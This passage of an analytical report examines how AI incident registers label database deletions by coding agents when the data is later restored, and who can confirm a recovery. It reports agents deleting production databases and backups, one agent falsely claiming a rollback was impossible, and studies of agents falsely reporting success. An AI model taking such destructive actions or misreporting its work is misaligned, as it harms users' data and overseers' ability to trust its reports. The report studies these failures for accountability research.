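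On these steps, PocketOS would get no credit for the copy that Railway found, and DataTalks.Club would get none for the snapshot that only Amazon could see. Baude would get the credit given to an untested backup. This helps the near-miss position least, because that position depends on recovery being a safeguard, and several of the best-known recoveries were not safeguards for the people they rescued. The OECD's 2023 draft would have led to the opposite result, because it reserved "near-miss" for cases where people avoided harm through circumstance.

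Fixed steps are better for a public register because the people filing reports have a stake in the result. A company deciding how much to spend on its own backups has no reason to deceive itself, so it can use the full calculation. In the example above, raising the chance of recovery from 50% to 90% reduces the expected loss by $192,000 per deletion. If the company expects one such deletion every 50 years, the improvement is worth about $3,840 a year, enough to pay for many practice restores.

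## When the label is fixed, and on whose word

A deletion that will later be reversed looks the same on the first day as a permanent one. When the furniture shop lost its orders, a reporter could truthfully have written at noon on Monday that they were gone, but that was no longer true by Tuesday morning. Anyone who labelled the event on Monday had to guess whether the orders would be recovered or take someone's word for it. Public registers of AI incidents often face this problem because they rely on news reports, many of which appear within days of the event.

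### How the OECD's monitor labels an event

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public website that gathers incidents and hazards from the news. An earlier count in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December 2026 the total was about 19,565, according to the OECD. The OECD's methodology page describes how an event gets its label:

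1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that concern AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads Event Registry's summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, using their full text. If the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one.
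4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, type of harm and other details from three articles by different outlets. It does this when the event joins the monitor.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the event gets its own entry.

The process runs daily on events from the previous one to four days and can add articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably form a separate event.

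None of these steps checks whether lost data was recovered. If the furniture shop told a newspaper on Saturday that it had recovered every order, the article would come too late for Monday's entry. It could even produce a second entry about the same deletion and so raise the count. *A pragmatic classification framework* concludes that the four-day limit probably splits some incidents across several entries. It adds that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with some double counting is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is less reassuring for recovered actions, because it may be unclear whether they caused any harm.

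Setting the label by a vote among articles also favors early reports. If six articles describe a total loss on Monday and two report the recovery on Wednesday, the label will be based on the six earlier articles.

The OECD does not verify the news reports, and each entry carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its members. An incident label on the monitor therefore shows how a language model classified press reports and is not an OECD ruling. The OECD is relabelling entries from before November 2024 only to apply its current method, not because new facts have emerged.

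### The monitor's entries on four deletions

The AI-generated explanation in the OECD monitor's entry on Replit bases the incident label on "permanent data loss and operational disruption". But Lemkin had posted a correction, saying that the rollback had worked, days before Fortune (2025) covered the story on 23 July. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the post with the date 18 July, while The Register dates it 19 July, perhaps because of time zones.

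The four-day limit therefore doesn't explain the mistake. A likelier cause is that some outlets repeated what the agent had told Lemkin. Analytics India Magazine, for example, reported that "there was no way to reverse the operation" and that the agent's own logs confirmed this. The entry doesn't show which three articles the model used for its summary.

Three other OECD entries describe deletions by agents, and all three have the incident label: *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*; *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, which is about DataTalks.Club; and *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*.

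| Entry | Does it mention recovery? | Would the label be right without the claim of lost data? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | Unclear, because nobody has established what the disruption cost |
| PocketOS | No | Yes, because rental firms had to serve customers without their bookings |
| DataTalks.Club | Only "mitigation steps" | Just about, because of the founder's extra support fee |
| GPT-5.6 | No | Impossible to tell from the entry |

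The PocketOS entry describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure comes from Crane's Saturday post, so the entry seems to reflect what people knew before the recovery. ITPro's article on the deletion does report the recovery. The entry also lists the industry as real estate, though PocketOS mainly serves car rental firms. The model may have misclassified it because of the word "rental".

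The DataTalks.Club entry states that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data". This error is hard to blame on early reporting, because the entry cites the founder's own account, written after Amazon had restored the database. The entry also places the event in a "critical infrastructure context". A free course platform is not critical infrastructure in the OECD's sense. The model probably mislabeled it because engineers use "infrastructure" for any servers and networks.

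The GPT-5.6 entry combines deletions that several developers reported. One of them might have restored everything from a backup within minutes while another permanently lost a business database. A single serious loss would justify labeling the whole entry an incident, but that label would hide any near-misses among the other deletions. To correct the entry, someone would have to separate the deletions and find out how each one ended.

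In these four entries, the label is more reliable than the reasons given for it. Errors in the reasons still matter to researchers who reuse the data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines the monitor's entries with those from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, to study 1,901 incidents. If only the monitor covers an event, the study uses a language model to judge whether harm occurred, apparently from the monitor's summary. The model could count a harmless deletion as harmful if the summary called the loss permanent.

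### The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, and their entry on Replit, number 1152, is more accurate than the monitor's. They write that the agent "incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible, delaying recovery", which implies that a recovery took place. But in the next sentence they report "significant data loss", and their title refers to the "Loss of Production Data". Both could be true of a temporary loss, but the editors never explain that it was temporary. The Register's article, one of the five reports attached to the entry, quotes Lemkin's post about the successful rollback, so the entry already includes the evidence for a clearer description.

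The database includes near harm as well as harm, so learning that data was recovered would seldom change whether an event belongs in it, but it could change the description. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to update a description when new information changes the essential event, the harm or the AI's part in it, and a recovery seems to qualify. Editors may also add a dated note about a later development, and the guide's template for these notes includes "restored" among its verbs. The notes are optional, and the one on entry 1152 only mentions a similar deletion by Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent.

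The PocketOS entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1469*, ends its description with a brief mention that Railway "helped recover data and patch safeguards". The guide recommends about 500 characters for a description, so there is usually room for a clause like this.

A correction should preserve the record of what people believed earlier. Atherton and McGregor warn against hindsight bias and want editors to distinguish what was known at each stage. If an editor replaced "significant data loss" with "all data restored" and removed the agent's false claim, readers wouldn't learn why Lemkin thought the contacts were gone.

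### Who can confirm a recovery

An editor correcting an entry needs someone to confirm that the data is back. Asking the agent is usually quickest, and it has no money or reputation at stake, but its reports are unreliable. Replit's agent was too pessimistic about recovery, though most research on agents' reports concerns the opposite mistake of claiming a success that didn't happen.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the systems they had worked on. In AppWorld, a test built around personal apps, the types of agent that explicitly report when they have finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. In parts of another test, tau2-bench, the rate was 44% to 52%, but only 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions. This is a strong reason to have something other than the agent check a restored database.

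One case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) particularly resembles a recovery. An agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all got the same indexes, which help a database find records quickly. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but for some tables its code stopped before adding the indexes. An agent that restores a deleted table could confirm that the table exists without noticing that part of it is missing.

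Users complain about this in ordinary work too. Of the user reports studied in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% involved an agent misstating what it had done, and 3.2% involved one misstating the condition of the system it was working in. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents get such things wrong overall. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6, the model in the monitor's entry on several developers' deletions.

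The user is a better witness because they know what the data should look like. The furniture shop's staff can check whether last week's orders are there. But users may gain attention or a refund by reporting a dramatic loss, and The Stack asked whether Lemkin was "trolling for engagement". A company with worried customers has the opposite incentive, to announce a full recovery before anyone has checked. Lemkin's statement that the rollback worked is fairly credible because it weakened his public complaint. Users can also be wrong in good faith, as Grigorev could have been if Amazon's staff hadn't found a snapshot he couldn't see.

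The vendor that stores the data can usually see when it made a copy and whether a restore finished. But it also has the most obvious interest in reporting success, since an unrecovered loss damages its reputation and may lead to compensation claims. And it can't easily tell whether the restored records are real. Some of Lemkin's contacts, for example, may have been fake.

Outsiders such as reporters and database editors have less at stake, though reporters have a reason to emphasise the damage over the recovery. Their main problem is lack of access. According to Replit's documentation, only people who can already edit a Replit database may restore it, so a reporter can't test the recovery independently. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that outsiders can't analyse incidents recorded only in a developer's internal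 reports.

Often the best available evidence is agreement between parties with opposing interests. Lemkin and Replit had reason to disagree about the damage, as did Crane and Railway, yet both pairs reported that the data was restored. For DataTalks.Club, the public evidence comes mainly from Grigorev. A dated restore log and record counts from before the deletion and after the restore would be better evidence than anyone's word, but none of the published accounts of these three cases includes both.

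The OECD's planned form for public submissions would help a little. Perset and colleagues require submitters to state their relation to the event, for example as a user, an affected party or an employee of the developer. They also want people to be able to add to existing reports, so a user could report a restore that came after the summary. Without a field for recovery, though, the user would have to put this in the free text.

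### Provisional labels and later corrections

A register that learns of a recovery late can treat its first label as provisional, keep the label but amend the severity, or record the recovery in a separate field. The choice affects incident counts, which people often read as a trend. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but cautioned that the rise partly reflected media coverage.

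Suppose a register receives 100 reports of deletions every month, all describing permanent loss. After 30 days it turns out that in 20 cases people restored the data before the loss caused any harm, in 50 they restored it after some harm, and in 30 they never recovered it and suffered harm. Under the OECD definitions, 80 of these cases are incidents and 20 are near-misses.

| Approach | Incidents counted at first | Incidents counted after 30 days | What a later reader can see |
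|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional label | 100 | 80 | The corrected label |
| Fixed label, amended severity | 100 | 100 | Lower grades for some events |
| Fixed label, recovery field | 100 | 100 | 70 recoveries and 30 lasting losses |

A provisional label eventually gives the right total but inflates the most recent months on any chart. Every settled month shows 80 incidents while the newest shows 100, so incidents always seem to have just risen by 25%. The register could avoid this by leaving unsettled months off the chart. It would also need enough staff to do the reviews. If they reviewed only half of the entries, about 90 would remain incidents, so having fewer reviewers in a given year would make harm appear to increase.

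The Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recoveries each took about two days or less, so even a one-week review would catch many cases. Thirty days seems more sensible because the losses are clearer by then and much of the history that providers keep has expired, which makes a later restore less likely. Reviewers must also be able to change a label to a more serious one, since the furniture shop might report a complete restore on Tuesday and discover three weeks later that 60 orders are missing. If nobody replies by the review date, the register should mark the outcome as unknown and keep the incident label, because removing it would reward companies for staying silent.

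A fixed label keeps old counts stable, so the total for March will be the same when someone looks it up in December. But it also leaves the 20 near-misses in the count, which can hide progress. If better backups raised harmless recoveries from 20 to 40 a month, real incidents would fall from 80 to 60, but the published figure would stay at 100. Only readers who checked the severity grades would notice the improvement. This matters less under the definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which counts near-misses as incidents.

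A separate field can record whether people recovered all, part or none of the data, when they did so, and who confirmed it. Readers can then count lasting losses while the original label stays the same. The field can't separate the 20 harmless recoveries from the 50 harmful ones, so the register would still need a grade for actual severity. An empty field must mean "not known", because readers who take it to mean "not recovered" will repeat the monitor's mistake about Replit.

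Corrections can make earlier research impossible to reproduce unless the register keeps its old versions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a public collection of agent failures whose maintainers correct records in place, note the source of each correction and never reuse an identifier. On 5 September 2026 they froze the set of events used in their own analysis, and they give later updates separate version numbers. Researchers can therefore check the published results against the frozen set while corrections to the live records continue.

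Late reports also have to be added to the right entry. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links each new report to similar incidents already in the AI Incident Database. A story about a restored database could then be added to the entry for the original deletion, even weeks later. The OECD's monitor would probably create a new entry instead. An editor would still have to read the story and decide what it changes. The editor should also record when the recovery happened, because the article's date can be misleading. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, notes that a publication date may belong to an early report, follow-up coverage or later commentary.
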